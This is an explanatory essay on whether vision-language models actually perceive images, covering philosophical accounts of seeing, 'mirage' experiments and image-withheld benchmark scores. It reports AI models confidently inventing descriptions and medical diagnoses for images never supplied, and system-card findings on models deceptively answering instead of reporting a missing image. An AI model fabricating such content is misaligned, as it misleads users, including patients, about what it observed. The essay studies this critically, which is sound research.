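# Why a correct description of an image does not show that a multimodal model perceived it

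## What is the difference between describing an image correctly and perceiving it?

A vision-language model (VLM) is a neural network that takes images and text as input and produces text. People use VLMs to caption photographs, read documents, answer questions about medical scans and steer robots, and the large commercial chatbots also accept images. A correct description of a picture does not show that a VLM perceived what the picture shows, because the model could produce the same sentence from the pixels, from hints in the question, from material it absorbed in training, or by inventing a detail that happens to be right.

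*Vision Language Models are Biased* (Vo, Dang and colleagues, 2025) uses the example of a sports shoe with the Adidas logo. If a VLM is shown a photograph of the shoe and asked how many stripes the logo has, "three" is the correct answer. The same answer would also be correct from a model that never received the photograph and had only encountered the brand name in text.

### From pixels to words

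*From Pixels to Prompts* (Vo, 2026), a textbook on these models, divides a VLM into a visual encoder, a language model and a mechanism that joins the two. The encoder receives a picture as a grid of numbers, three for each pixel (red, green and blue). It cuts the grid into small square patches, writes out each patch's numbers as a list and multiplies that list by a matrix learned in training. The result is a vector, a list of numbers of fixed length. The encoder adds a second vector that gives the patch's position in the picture. The vectors then pass through a stack of layers that update each vector with information from all the others. After these layers, the vector for a patch of white leather can also carry information about the stripe beside the patch and the shoe around it.

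According to *Dynamic Token Merging for Efficient Vision-Language Models* (2026), the encoder in Google's open model Gemma 3 divides an image of 896 by 896 pixels into patches 14 pixels on a side, producing a 64 by 64 grid of 4,096 vectors. Averaging over neighbouring positions then shrinks the grid to 16 by 16, so the language model receives 256 vectors, each representing a square of the image 56 pixels wide. A thin extra stripe on a distant shoe can affect the answer only if some trace of it remains after the averaging.

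The language model receives the image vectors alongside the question. It breaks text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and represents each token as a vector too, so a projection step only has to bring the image vectors to the same length. In the model behind *Youtu-Parsing-Omni* (2026), a picture of 448 by 448 pixels becomes 196 vectors that enter the language model just as word vectors do. The *Xiaomi-Lens-0 Technical Report* (2026) describes the same arrangement of encoder, merger and projector. *Believing Is Seeing* (Vankadaru and DuTell, 2026) compared eleven open models with eight architectures, some of which use other designs. Fuyu-8B has no separate encoder and feeds projected patches straight into the language model. Llama-3.2-11B-Vision keeps the image vectors out of the text sequence and connects them to it through cross-attention, a separate set of links between the two.

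The language model then writes. At each step it computes a probability for every token in its vocabulary, picks one, adds it to the text and starts again. With v for the image vectors, q for the question and t₁, t₂, … for the tokens of the answer, the probability of a whole answer is

p(t₁, …, tₙ | q, v) = p(t₁ | q, v) × p(t₂ | t₁, q, v) × … × p(tₙ | t₁, …, tₙ₋₁, q, v)

The weights, the billions of numbers that training has fixed, are part of p and determine how it turns the picture, the question and the earlier words into probabilities. The model computes the probability of "three" from the photograph, the text so far and the weights, but the photograph need not affect the result. Once the model has written "the Adidas logo has", those words are input for the next step, and "three" is a likely continuation whatever v contains.

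A model's weights also hold a lot of information before it receives an image. *An Introduction to Vision-Language Modeling* (Bordes, Pang and colleagues, 2024) describes how developers avoid the expense of training a VLM from scratch by attaching an encoder to a language model that has already learned from text. The developers of Frozen, an early system, trained only the encoder and a mapping, and left the language model's weights unchanged. MiniGPT-4's developers trained only one linear projection, which took about ten hours on four graphics processors. What such a model outputs about sports brands can therefore draw on text that its language model processed before it was connected to an encoder. Text also contains many visual facts. Vo and colleagues mention, for example, that the US flag has 50 stars and 13 stripes and that a chicken has two legs. Other models learn from text and images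 together from the start, so their weights can also hold information learned from images.

### The sentence and what caused it

Whether the answer "three" is true of the photograph is a separate question from why the model produced it, though the two are easily confused. Anyone with the photograph can check the answer by counting the stripes. The count doesn't explain why the model gave that answer, because that depends on what happened inside its computation. Asking the model for its reasons yields more generated text, and we would then need to know why the model produced that text.

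Asadi, O'Sullivan and colleagues (2026) found in *Mirage* that leading models confidently describe images nobody supplied, and that these descriptions, read on their own, look just like ones based on real pictures. Even when a picture is supplied, the output alone does not reveal whether the model's answer was based on it. *Mirage Probes* (2026) therefore compares that answer with the one the same model gives when the image is missing.

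A correct description can also depend on the image without depending on the thing described. Shanahan (2022), in *Talking About Large Language Models*, imagines a VLM that receives a picture of a dog and correctly outputs that it is a picture of a dog. The model may have produced those words because of a kennel behind the dog, since kennels and dogs go together in the training data. Shanahan attributes this to the link between picture and words being correlational, whereas the link between human words and the shared world is causal. That seems too strong as an account of a single run, because the pixels do enter the computation, and a footnote in the paper concedes that the computation has causal structure. Even so, the pixels that lead the model to output "dog" could be those of the kennel.

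*Evidence-RL* (2026) turns that distinction into a training method. It neutralises the region containing the relevant object, does the same to matched regions elsewhere, and checks whether the model's support for its answer falls more when the relevant region is neutralised. In the shoe example, covering the stripes should reduce that support more than covering an equal area of sole.

### Matching is not enough

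Philosophers described the same gap in human vision long before VLMs existed. In *The Causal Theory of Perception*, Grice (1961) imagines someone to whom it looks as if there is a clock on a shelf. A clock really is there, in front of the person's eyes, but an expert is producing the impression by stimulating the person's brain, and the impression stays the same when someone removes the clock. Grice thought we would be inclined to say that the person did not see the clock, because it played no part in producing the impression. In a companion case, a pillar stands where one appears to stand, but a mirror hides it and reflects a similar pillar from elsewhere. The person's impression matches the hidden pillar, but the person sees the reflected one.

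*Veridical Hallucination and Prosthetic Vision* (Lewis, 1980) uses the term veridical hallucination for an experience that matches the scene before a person's eyes although the person does not see it. The hard cases are those in which the scene helps cause the experience, and one of them closely resembles the shoe example. A blind person has electrodes in the brain that produce the experience of a certain kind of landscape. A light meter on the person's head switches them on whenever the average brightness of the scene passes a threshold. By chance, a landscape of that kind lies ahead and is bright enough. The scene causes a matching experience but contributes only its brightness, and the electrodes supply the rest. A VLM that registers the outline of a familiar logo and fills in the number of stripes from its weights is in much the same position.

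Lewis considers the match an accident because the experience would not have changed to fit a different scene. He argues that seeing requires counterfactual dependence, meaning that the experience would have varied with the scene, and he sets two conditions for it. First, there must be a large class of possible scenes, any of which would cause a closely matching experience. Second, that class must divide into many subclasses, such that scenes from different subclasses would cause different experiences. The second condition excludes pitch-dark scenes, which all cause the same experience, even though that experience is accurate as far as it goes.

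On Lewis's account, seeing does not require a particular mechanism. He holds that blind people fitted with a prosthetic eye made of a television camera, a computer and electrodes would see, so a VLM's unusual way of processing images does not count against it. If the prosthetic eye has a loose wire, its owner sees only while the wire touches its contact, so seeing depends on how the device is working at the time, not on its long-run record. Lewis also says that a person under hypnotic suggestion, to whom every Martian looks like a black cat, still sees when there are no Martians about. By the same reasoning, a VLM that fails on doctored logos may still perceive the colour of the shoe. Seeing also comes in degrees, since the match with the scene can be closer or looser and can hold across more or fewer scenes.

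A VLM can be said to perceive an image if its output depends on what the pixels show, so that a relevantly different picture would have produced a correspondingly different output. This definition replaces visual experience in Lewis's account with text, and it implies nothing about consciousness.

This definition is also a stipulation, and ordinary usage would not support a stronger claim. In *Folk intuitions about the causal theory of perception*, Roberts, Allen and Schmidtke presented cases modelled on Grice's to people without philosophical training, mostly students, and analysed 68 people's answers. On a scale from 1 (strong disagreement) to 10 (strong agreement), the claim that one sees the pillar behind the mirror averaged 2.1. The clock case averaged 4.4, with a quarter of respondents choosing 1 and 15% choosing 10. People apparently agree that an obstacle prevents seeing, but disagree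 about whether a broken causal link alone does. This is a problem for the view that dependence is part of what the word "see" means, but not for the definition used here, which was chosen because users of a VLM need to know whether the model would have given a different count for a different shoe.

Ahmed, Miah and colleagues (2026), in *Teaching Vision-Language Models to Decline*, give dependence a mathematical form. Take a question Q and two images, V and V′, drawn independently from those that go with it. Measure how far the model's probabilities over answers differ between the two, using the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is zero only when two distributions are identical. The average over questions and images is the model's grounding:

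G = E[ KL( p(· | Q, V) ‖ p(· | Q, V′) ) ]

G is zero exactly when the answer distribution never changes with the image. But Lewis requires more than a positive G. A model that answered "five" to one photograph of a three-stripe shoe and "nineteen" to another would have a positive G, because G measures whether answers differ between images, not whether they match what the images show.

Training does not guarantee that a VLM uses the image. VLMs learn by raising the probability of the recorded answers, and Ahmed and colleagues prove that the lowest average loss a model can reach without the image exceeds the lowest it can reach with it by exactly I(A; V | Q), the information the image carries about the answer once the question is known. Suppose that 99 of every 100 training pictures that accompany a question about Adidas stripes show three. A model that always puts 99% on "three" and 1% on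 the alternative has an average loss of about 0.056 (in natural-log units), so perfect counting could reduce the loss by no more than that. The training objective therefore gives almost no reward for counting on such questions. The reward for using the image can be much larger on other questions. Across the ten domains that Ahmed and colleagues tested, having the image raised accuracy by 1.2 to 77.3 percentage points.

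### The Censor

Lewis ends with a hard case for the test. A person's eyes work normally, and through them the scene causes a matching experience. But a censor is standing by, and would produce exactly the same experience by other means if the scene were different. In the actual case the censor does nothing, yet a different scene would not have changed the experience. Lewis keeps to the test and calls this veridical hallucination as well, reasoning that the person has no capacity to discriminate by sight.

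In *Censored Vision*, Le Catt (1982) replied that the censor case is a clear case of seeing. (Bruce Le Catt was a pseudonym of Lewis's.) He proposed repairing the account by checking dependence step by step. There is an intermediate stage between the scene and the experience, such as a signal in the optic nerve. If the scene had been different, that signal would have been different. If the signal had been different while everything earlier stayed the same, with the censor already idle, the experience would have been different too. Each stage depends on the one before it, although the experience does not vary with the scene.

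In a VLM, the censor corresponds to the prior, meaning what the model expects before the image has any influence. Suppose the three stripes on an ordinary logo cause the model to output "three", but with four stripes the prior would override the pixels and the output would still be "three". Changing the image and seeing the same answer would then suggest that the pixels never mattered, even though they caused the answer for the ordinary logo.

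There is evidence that a model can encode what an image shows and still describe it incorrectly. Nooralahzadeh, Rohanian and colleagues (2026), in *Arbitration Failure, Not Perceptual Blindness*, found that models that answer "yellow" about a picture of a blue banana encode the blue about as strongly as when they answer correctly. Vankadaru and DuTell found that evidence from the image reaches the answer through the same pathway whether or not it conflicts with the model's prior. A wrong answer about an altered picture therefore shows that the output did not follow the image, but not whether the model registered what was in it.

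Le Catt's repair does not fully settle the question for a VLM, because it assumes that the censor is separate from the mechanism that sees. Le Catt grants that the verdict is unclear when they are the same mechanism. In a VLM, the same weights process the image and hold the prior, and Vankadaru and DuTell conclude that the override arises on the model's ordinary pathway for reading images. *Perception as Controlled Hallucination* presents another position, that perception requires the scene to produce the experience, whereas Lewis requires only that the scene make a difference to it. If the scene must produce the experience, a censor that never intervenes would presumably not matter. Researchers can study VLMs without resolving these questions if they distinguish the claim that the pixels influenced the model's internal state from the claim that the output would have changed to match if the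 pixels had been different. The definition of perception by the output's dependence on the image requires the second claim.

### How much a correct answer proves

How much a correct answer shows depends on what else could have produced it. If a model correctly states the number of stripes on a shoe in an image, it may have perceived the number or recalled it from training. The answer favours whichever hypothesis makes it more probable. The ratio of its probabilities under the two hypotheses, called the likelihood ratio, is the factor by which the odds between them should shift.

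| Picture | Answer | Probability if the model perceives | Probability if the model recalls | Likelihood ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary logo, three stripes | "three" | 0.95 | 0.98 | 0.97 |
| Altered logo, four stripes | "four" | 0.90 | 0.02 | 45 |

Suppose a model that counts the stripes in a famous logo has a 0.95 chance of answering correctly, because it sometimes miscounts, while a model that recalls the logo has a 0.98 chance. Someone who began at even odds would, on reading "three", put the chance that the model perceived the stripes at 49%. Twenty correct answers about twenty ordinary logos, if independent, would lower that chance to about 35%, because each correct answer is slightly more likely to come from recall than from counting.

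With the altered logo, a single answer of "four" raises the same person's confidence that the model perceived the image from 50% to about 98%. A sceptic who began at nine to one against perception would end at five to one in favour. The answer is stronger evidence because the recalling model no longer gets it right, even though the perceiving model does slightly worse on the altered picture than on the ordinary one. Vo and colleagues tested five real models, which scored 100% on unaltered pictures but averaged 17.05% when counting in altered ones.

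The ratio depends heavily on the 0.02, which assumes that nothing except the pixels points to "four". If the altered photograph and its answer were in the training data, a recalling model might output "four" with probability 0.80, and the ratio would drop from 45 to about 1.1. A question that mentions an extra stripe would have a similar effect.

A correct description is weak evidence that a model used the picture if someone could have predicted the description without looking, but much of what people photograph is hard to predict. Suppose a photograph shows somebody's desk, with a red mug to the left of a notebook open at a drawing of a heron. Unless that photograph was in the training data, the model could recall very little that would help it describe the scene, so a correct description is strong evidence that it used the picture.

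### Routes to the same words

Besides recalling the answer, a model can guess it from the question, the answer options or the earlier conversation, without perceiving the image. For example, if a question asks how many stripes are on a logo and names Adidas, it nearly gives the answer away, and a model choosing between 3, 11 and 40 stripes doesn't need the photograph.

When the model relies on recall, it can draw on text about the brand, other pictures of the logo, or this photograph and its caption, if they were in the training data.

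A model can also hallucinate, adding details that it did not get from the image. These details can still be true, sometimes by luck and more often because they are typical. Most sports shoes have laces, so a model that mentions laces without detecting them in the image will usually be right.

Guessing, recall and hallucination overlap. A model can guess "three" stripes from the word "Adidas" only because it learned that association in training, and a typical hallucination also comes from learned associations. In all three cases, the detail in the photograph could have been different without changing the answer.

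One description can mix all of these sources. Suppose a model outputs "A white Adidas running shoe with three black stripes and a cushioned sole, standing on a wooden floor." The white and the wooden floor may come from the pixels, while "running" may come from a user who asked about running shoes. The model may have recalled the number of stripes after detecting the outline of the logo in the pixels, and it may have guessed the cushioned sole because such shoes usually have one. Every phrase can be true, but a reader can't tell from the sentence where each came from. Even a single word can have more than one source, as when the brand name brings the probability of "three" to 0.90 and the stripes in the photograph raise it to 0.97. Because a model can perceive the floor and recall the logo in the same description, a test has to check each claim separately.

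## How can a model be right about an image it never received?

In an image-withheld test, researchers ask a vision-language model about a picture without sending the picture. The model has only the question and its weights to work from, so anything it gets right must come from guessing, recall or luck.

The model can answer without the image because it assigns a probability to every possible next token whether or not its input includes image vectors. After "What type of fracture is visible in this chest X-ray?", the likely continuations include the names of common fractures, and one of them may well fit the X-ray the questioner had in mind.

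Researchers knew about this weakness before chatbots accepted images. Asadi and colleagues trace attempts to address it back to work on visual question answering (answering questions about pictures), including Goyal and colleagues' *Making the V in VQA Matter* (2017) and Agrawal and colleagues' *Don't Just Assume; Look and Answer* (2018). Goyal and colleagues paired each question with two similar pictures that called for different answers, so a system that ignored the picture would get at least one wrong. Systems of that period mostly answered in a word or two, while a current VLM can also describe in detail a picture it never received.

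### Phantom-0

Asadi and colleagues wrote Phantom-0, a set of 200 open-ended questions, to measure how often this happens. It has ten questions in each of 20 categories, on such things as what signs of disease a retinal photograph shows, what number is on a licence plate, what a circuit does or which movement a painting belongs to. The researchers sent each question as text alone, with no system prompt (the standing instructions a developer can put before a user's message) and no hint that a picture was missing. If a question also made sense without a picture, such as one about the phase of the moon, they added an instruction to answer from the image.

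The researchers use "mirage" to mean a confident description of an image nobody supplied. The mirage rate is the share of answers that neither mention the missing image nor express any doubt. All the models they tested, including GPT-5, Gemini-3-Pro, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Claude Opus 4.5, had average mirage rates above 60% across the categories, and some newer versions had higher rates than the versions they replaced.

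The invented details are very specific. Gemini-3-Pro said a licence plate was from Texas and read BYR 3342, and that a crowd contained ninety-eight people. Asked the same question about a histology slide, GPT-5 said it showed kidney tissue, while Claude Sonnet 4.5 said it showed cardiac muscle and mentioned the branching fibres. If the questioner had been holding a slide of kidney tissue, GPT-5 would have been right without receiving the image.

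The mirage rate is a rougher measure than these examples suggest. It measures how often a model answers without mentioning a missing image or showing uncertainty, whether or not the answer describes anything visual. Answering "Saturn" to a question about a celestial object therefore counts as a mirage, but a long invented description with one hedge in it does not. GPT-5 also judged all the responses, including its own. Judging errors seem unlikely to explain rates above 60%, but small differences between models may not mean much.

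The mirage rate also depends on the prompt. When Asadi and colleagues added a common evaluation instruction to base statements on the visual evidence, most models produced mirages 90–100% of the time. The same models acknowledged a missing image more often in the companies' own chat apps than through the developer interfaces. That difference disappeared once the researchers added a line saying the message had one attachment.

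### Invented diagnoses

Asadi and colleagues also asked Gemini-3-Pro to describe a medical image and give a final diagnosis. They repeated the request 200 times for each of five kinds of image (a skin mole, an electrocardiogram, a brain MRI, a chest X-ray and a pathology image), changing only the random seed. "Normal" was among the most common single results, and so was the category for refusals, empty replies and remarks that there was no image, but the diseases together clearly outnumbered them. Frequent diagnoses included melanoma, carcinoma and STEMI, a type of heart attack that needs immediate treatment.

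Each of these prompts began by falsely stating that one image was attached. The researchers included this statement to imitate the information that software sends with a real upload, so the result is a fair guide to what might happen when an upload fails without anyone noticing. It is a poorer guide to what the model does when nobody has misinformed it. Asking for a final diagnosis also suggests that there is something to diagnose. The experiment used only one model. In Phantom-0, GPT-5 reported no acute abnormality on a chest X-ray that was also never provided.

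Still, the skew is some evidence about where invented details come from. A typical detail is often true, as with the laces on a sports shoe, but what is typical in a model's training data may not be typical in the world. People probably write more about moles that turn out to be melanomas than about the far more common harmless ones. If so, a model that fills in the most likely text will be wrong about most people's moles.

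### Benchmark scores without pictures

Phantom-0's questions have no correct answers because they never had images. To measure how often a model is right without the image, Asadi and colleagues removed the images or video frames from six established benchmarks. Three are medical or biological: VQA-RAD (radiology), MicroVQA (microscopy) and MedXpertQA-MM (expert-level medicine). The other three, MMMU-Pro, Video-MMMU and Video-MME, cover academic subjects and general video. The researchers tested four leading models of late 2025: Claude Opus 4.5, OpenAI's GPT-5.1, and Google's Gemini-2.5-Pro and its successor, Gemini-3-Pro.

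The mirage score is a model's accuracy without images divided by its accuracy with them. On average, the models kept 70–80% of their accuracy without the images. Averages for individual benchmarks ranged from 60% to 99%, with the medical benchmarks towards the top.

The researchers used the same prompts in both conditions, so the prompts still referred to an image after it had been removed. The multiple-choice prompts also included an instruction to select exactly one answer, and a model that followed this instruction could not decline. The score therefore reflects how well a model can infer the answer from the question's text when it has to answer, not how often it would choose to answer if it could decline.

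A model that has to choose will also be right some of the time by chance. Suppose it has some real basis for its answer on a share k of the questions and picks at random on the rest. If c is the chance of a random pick being right, its accuracy is

a = k + (1 − k)c, which gives k = (a − c) / (1 − c)

Writing a₀ for accuracy without images and a₁ for accuracy with them, the ratio of the two values of k is

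(a₀ − c) / (a₁ − c)

GPT-5.1 answered 43.8% of MicroVQA's 1,042 questions correctly without images (456 questions) and 61.5% with them, so its mirage score, the ratio of the two, is 0.71. According to Asadi and colleagues, the questions have five options, so c, the chance of guessing correctly, is 20%. By the formula, GPT-5.1 had a basis for its answer on about 30% of the questions without images and 52% with them, which lowers the ratio to 0.57. If the questions had four options, the ratio would be 0.51.

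The paper gives enough figures to repeat the calculation for three models on three benchmarks. Chance accuracy is 20% for MicroVQA and MedXpertQA-MM and 25% for MMMU-Pro, based on the number of answer options the paper lists.

| Benchmark | Model | Without images | With images | Mirage score | After removing chance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MicroVQA | GPT-5.1 | 43.8% | 61.5% | 0.71 | 0.57 |
| MicroVQA | Gemini-2.5-Pro | 44.9% | 63.5% | 0.71 | 0.57 |
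| MicroVQA | Gemini-3-Pro | 32.1% | 68.8% | 0.47 | 0.25 |
| MedXpertQA-MM | GPT-5.1 | 43.9% | 65.5% | 0.67 | 0.52 |
| MedXpertQA-MM | Gemini-2.5-Pro | 49.2% | 65.9% | 0.75 | 0.64 |
| MedXpertQA-MM | Gemini-3-Pro | 37.9% | 77.8% | 0.49 | 0.31 |
| MMMU-Pro | GPT-5.1 | 47.9% | 76.0% | 0.63 | 0.45 |
| MMMU-Pro | Gemini-2.5-Pro | 49.6% | 68.0% | 0.73 | 0.57 |
| MMMU-Pro | Gemini-3-Pro | 44.6% | 81.0% | 0.55 | 0.35 |

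The nine mirage scores average 0.63, or 0.47 after removing chance. Text alone therefore accounts for much of these models' performance on the benchmarks, but for rather less than 70–80% of it. The correction matters most where random guessing does well. All 430 VQA-RAD test questions are yes-or-no, so a model that scored 75% with images would have a mirage score of 67% even if it guessed at random without them. A mirage score of 99% would hardly change, because the model's accuracy would be nearly the same with and without images.

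The table also contradicts Asadi and colleagues' claim that, for every model and benchmark they tested, accuracy without images exceeded the extra accuracy that images brought. Gemini-3-Pro scored 32.1% on MicroVQA without images, and the images added 36.7 points. On MedXpertQA-MM, it scored 37.9% without images, and the images added 39.9 points. The claim holds for the other seven model-benchmark pairs, although in two of those, both on MMMU-Pro, the images added more points than the model scored above chance without them.

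Gemini-3-Pro's scores are also hard to reconcile with the headline average. Its three scores in the table average 0.50, so it could reach 0.70 over all six benchmarks only by averaging about 0.90 on the other three, which is possible. The counts, which come from the part of the paper about filtering benchmarks, may instead belong to a different run from the headline figures. Gemini-3-Pro may also have declined to answer more often than the other two models, despite the instruction to choose. Refusals count as wrong answers, so they would lower its score without images and make it look more dependent on images than it is.

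### What the ratio leaves open

Press coverage treated the mirage score as a measure of how much the images contribute. The Decoder's *AI models confidently describe images they never saw* attributed "only the remaining 20 to 30 percent" of overall performance to the image.

The mirage score doesn't show how many answers a model got from the pictures, with or without the correction for chance. A model might answer 70 of 100 questions correctly without pictures and all 100 with them. Its mirage score would be 0.70 whether it used the pictures to answer all 100 questions or only the 30 it got wrong without them.

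The comparison does give a minimum for the share of questions that a model got right with the image and wrong without it. GPT-5.1's accuracy on MicroVQA rose by 17.7 points when the images were present, so that share was at least 17.7%. Some of those individual answers could be luck, but a gain of this size over 1,042 questions is too large to be luck overall, so GPT-5.1 does use images. Asadi and colleagues conclude that benchmark accuracy often doesn't show whether an answer rests on the image, and they say they do not claim that models never use images.

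### What the text gives away

GPT-5.1's 43.8% on MicroVQA is more than twice what random guessing would score, so the questions must contain a good deal of information about their answers. Ordinary subject knowledge also helps. Asadi and colleagues count 650 of the 1,042 questions as asking for a hypothesis or an experiment, and only 392 as testing perception. A model that has learned a lot of biology can reject a nonsensical experiment without seeing the microscope image. Medical questions may also include a written case description that narrows down the diagnosis.

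VQA-RAD offers less of this kind of help because its questions are about what is in the image, but a model can still use prevalence, meaning how common each answer is. If 70% of the questions about whether some finding is present had the answer "no", a model that always answered "no" would score 70%. The 20 points above the 50% expected by chance could be mistaken for evidence that the model used the images, when they would only reflect how often the finding occurs.

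MMMU-Pro excludes questions that text-only models could solve, to prevent this. The three models in the table still scored between 44.6% and 49.6% on it without images, compared with 25% for random guessing. This kind of filter removes only the questions that the models used for filtering could solve at the time.

Models may also have learned patterns in particular benchmarks. When Asadi and colleagues added a line to the prompt naming the dataset, Gemini-3-Pro's accuracy without images rose on both MicroVQA and MedXpertQA-MM. They suggest that the name helps because the model learned the dataset's structure from public training questions and from test questions that leaked into its training data. The result doesn't distinguish between these two explanations. The prompts in the main experiment also named the dataset, so the mirage scores include any gain from the name.

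### A chest X-ray model that cannot take X-rays

Asadi and colleagues then tested how well a model that cannot receive images could answer questions using such patterns. They started from Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct, a text-only language model with about 3 billion parameters (weights). The benchmark was ReXVQA, which has roughly 696,000 four-option questions about 160,000 chest X-ray studies from four US health systems. The questions cover whether a finding is present, where it is and what might explain it, as well as sizes and positions.

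The researchers trained the model on 100,000 questions and answers from the public training set, without the X-rays, using a single desktop-class machine with one graphics processor. They then tested it on questions that the benchmark's creators had kept private. The model scored higher than every frontier VLM in the comparison and beat the radiologists' average by more than 10%. It also wrote explanations that referred to features of the X-rays, and some of these explanations were indistinguishable from the reference explanations.

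Since the test set was private, the model can't have memorised its answers. Qwen2.5 also came out about nine months before ReXVQA, so the benchmark is unlikely to have been in its original training data. But the model could learn patterns in questions from this source from 100,000 examples. The wording of a question can presuppose a finding. For example, asking where the tip of a tube lies implies that the patient has a tube. The options can also reveal the answer if the correct one is usually longer or more cautious than the three wrong ones. Some findings are far more common than others, which makes them better guesses. Language models that help to write benchmark questions can introduce other patterns that no human reader would notice. Asadi and colleagues attribute the result to cues and patterns of this sort, but they did not measure how much each contributed.

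The comparison with radiologists favors the text-only model, which had trained on 100,000 questions of the same type, with answers. Radiologists do not prepare for work that way. The result shows that a system could top this benchmark and still be useless in a hospital, where X-rays do not come with four answer options. It does not show that the frontier VLMs relied on the same patterns as the text-only model. They scored lower, so they evidently did not exploit those patterns as fully.

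### Telling the model to guess

To find questions that don't need the image, test designers often tell a model that the image is missing and ask for its best guess. Asadi and colleagues compared this method with leaving the image out without telling the model. In both conditions, they gave GPT-5.1 the questions from MicroVQA, MedXpertQA-MM and MMMU-Pro without images. In guess-mode, they told the model that the image had been removed and asked it to guess and write down its reason. In mirage-mode, the prompt still implied that there was an image.

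The model was less accurate on all three benchmarks when told to guess than when left to assume there was an image. Across the 30 academic subjects in MMMU-Pro, it did worse when told to guess in 23, better in five and the same in two. If the two prompts were equally good and the subjects independent, a split at least this lopsided would occur only about once in a thousand tries, so the effect looks real, at least for this model and these two prompts.

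The result is still odd because the added sentence removes no information about the answer. A model that can work out the answer without that sentence should also be able to do so with it. Asadi and colleagues suggest that models operate in two modes. They propose that a model reasons cautiously from the obvious clues in the question when told to guess, but constructs a plausible picture when left to assume an image, and in doing so draws on associations and hidden patterns that it otherwise leaves unused.

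There are more ordinary explanations. A model told that the image is missing may decline to choose an option, which would be scored as an error, or it may choose a vague or non-committal option where one is available. The added text also includes an instruction to guess from the model's knowledge, which could steer it towards textbook facts and away from clues in how the options are written. The instruction to give written reasons also changes the task in a way unrelated to the image.

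Counting the refusals would help. If GPT-5.1 did just as well in both conditions on the questions it answered, caution would explain the whole gap without a second mode. Testing several differently worded prompts, all stating that the image is missing, would show whether that disclosure matters or only this phrasing of it. Asadi and colleagues acknowledge that they inferred the mechanism from behaviour. Whichever explanation is right, asking a model to guess will miss some of the questions it can answer without the picture.

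### Training a model to admit that the image is missing

Training can make a model more likely to say that an image is missing instead of answering a question about it. The *GPT-5 System Card* (2025), a safety report OpenAI published with the model, describes how OpenAI gave gpt-5-thinking, the version that reasons at length before answering, tasks that were partly or wholly impossible and rewarded it for saying that it could not do them. For some of these tasks, OpenAI deliberately removed something essential. The card gives the example of a question about an unavailable image, for which earlier models would make up an answer.

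To test the result, OpenAI removed all the images from CharXiv, a benchmark of questions about charts, and measured how often a classifier labelled the responses deceptive. The rate was 0.87 for o3, the previous reasoning model, and 0.09 for gpt-5-thinking. The two models differ in other ways, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of the training. But such a large drop makes it hard to argue that inventing an answer is unavoidable given how VLMs work.

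Several differences between OpenAI's test and Phantom-0 might explain how GPT-5 could average above 60% on Phantom-0, but nobody has run an experiment to show which of them matter. OpenAI's test closely resembles the training, since both involve requests with the image removed, whereas Phantom-0 covers birds, paintings and handwritten notes. The 0.09 figure is for the reasoning version only, while Asadi and colleagues also ran GPT models with reasoning switched off. The scoring also differs, because Phantom-0 counts every answer that raises no objection.

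OpenAI's next published results suggest that a model's tendency to report a missing image is fragile. *Update to GPT-5 System Card* (2025), which covers GPT-5.2, repeats the chart test and measures how often the model attempts an answer. When the prompt set strict output requirements, such as returning only an integer, GPT-5.1 attempted an answer 34.3% of the time and GPT-5.2 did so 88.8% of the time. With more lenient requirements, the rates were 34.1% and 54%.

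OpenAI attributes part of the increase to a conflict between two things it had trained the model to do. A reply limited to a single integer has no room to mention a missing chart, and GPT-5.2 prioritized the format. The figures partly support this explanation. Relaxing the format lowered GPT-5.2's rate by about 35 points but left it 20 points above GPT-5.1's, which hardly depended on the format. The benchmark prompts that Asadi and colleagues used create the same conflict because they demand exactly one answer. The conflict explains the main Phantom-0 run less well, since that run set no format.

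OpenAI appears to have stopped publishing the missing-image result after GPT-5.2. Its *GPT-5.4 Thinking System Card* (2026) reports deception rates on conversations chosen to resemble ordinary use. Neither the *GPT-5.5 System Card* (2026) nor the *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) lists a missing-image test among its contents. The *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports deception tests on coding tasks and on questions that require search when the search tool is broken, and its vision tests cover requests for prohibited content.

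The search test is the closest substitute, because the model also lacks something it needs and should say so. At the highest reasoning setting, GPT-5.6 Sol failed to say so ten times as often as GPT-6 Astra. This improvement is encouraging but may not carry over to images. Between GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2, the deception rate with broken browsing tools barely changed, from 9.4% to 9.1%, while the rate of answering questions about missing charts rose steeply.

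## How can memory fill in an image the model did receive?

A model that receives an image can still take part of its description from memory. It may add objects that usually appear in that kind of scene, repeat stored facts about a building or painting it has recognised, or reproduce something it learned from one particular training photograph. Tests that withhold the image miss much of this. Suppose a model recognises a kitchen and adds a sink only because kitchens usually have one. Without the image, nothing would prompt it to mention a sink, so someone using the test would conclude that the sink came from the image.

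### Objects that usually belong

Suppose a VLM receives a photograph and identifies the room as a kitchen from the cupboards and worktop. After it writes "a kitchen with", "a refrigerator" is a likely continuation, whether or not the photograph shows one.

Such an addition is true more often when the object is common in pictures of that kind. In *Statistics of high-level scene context*, Greene (2013) counted the objects that she and three other people had labelled in 3,499 photographs of 16 kinds of scene. Cabinets appeared in 96% of the kitchens and sinks in 63%. Refrigerators were not among the ten most common objects, so they appeared in at most 54% of the kitchens, the figure for bowls, which ranked tenth. Almost every kitchen has a refrigerator, but a photograph shows only part of the room. Greene makes a similar point about sandcastles, which are plausible on a beach although most beaches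 have none.

Let b be the share of kitchen photographs that contain an object. A model that adds the object to every kitchen without checking will be right with probability b. Now take a model that does check. It detects the object with probability d when it is there, never reports one by mistake, and sometimes adds one from habit after detecting nothing. The chance that such an addition is true is

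b(1 − d) / [b(1 − d) + (1 − b)]

The last column below uses d = 0.9.

| Object | Share of kitchens containing it (b) | Chance that an addition is true, no checking | Chance that an addition is true, after a 90% detector finds nothing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cabinet | 96% | 96% | 71% |
| Counter | 94% | 94% | 61% |
| Sink | 63% | 63% | 15% |
| Stove | 62% | 62% | 14% |
| Bowl | 54% | 54% | 11% |

A model that used the picture only to identify the room, then listed all five objects for every kitchen, would be right about 74% of them on average. The last column shows that better detection makes invented sinks much easier to catch, because most kitchens where the model detects no sink really have none. But even with better detection, most kitchens where the model mentions cabinets without detecting them do have cabinets, so checking descriptions against pictures will seldom expose the invention.

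### Counting the inventions that turn out false

Rohrbach, Hendricks and colleagues (2018), in *Object Hallucination in Image Captioning*, introduced a measure called CHAIR, which compares the objects a caption mentions with the objects people have marked in the picture. It has two versions:

CHAIRᵢ = objects mentioned that are not in the picture / all objects mentioned

CHAIRₛ = captions with at least one such object / all captions

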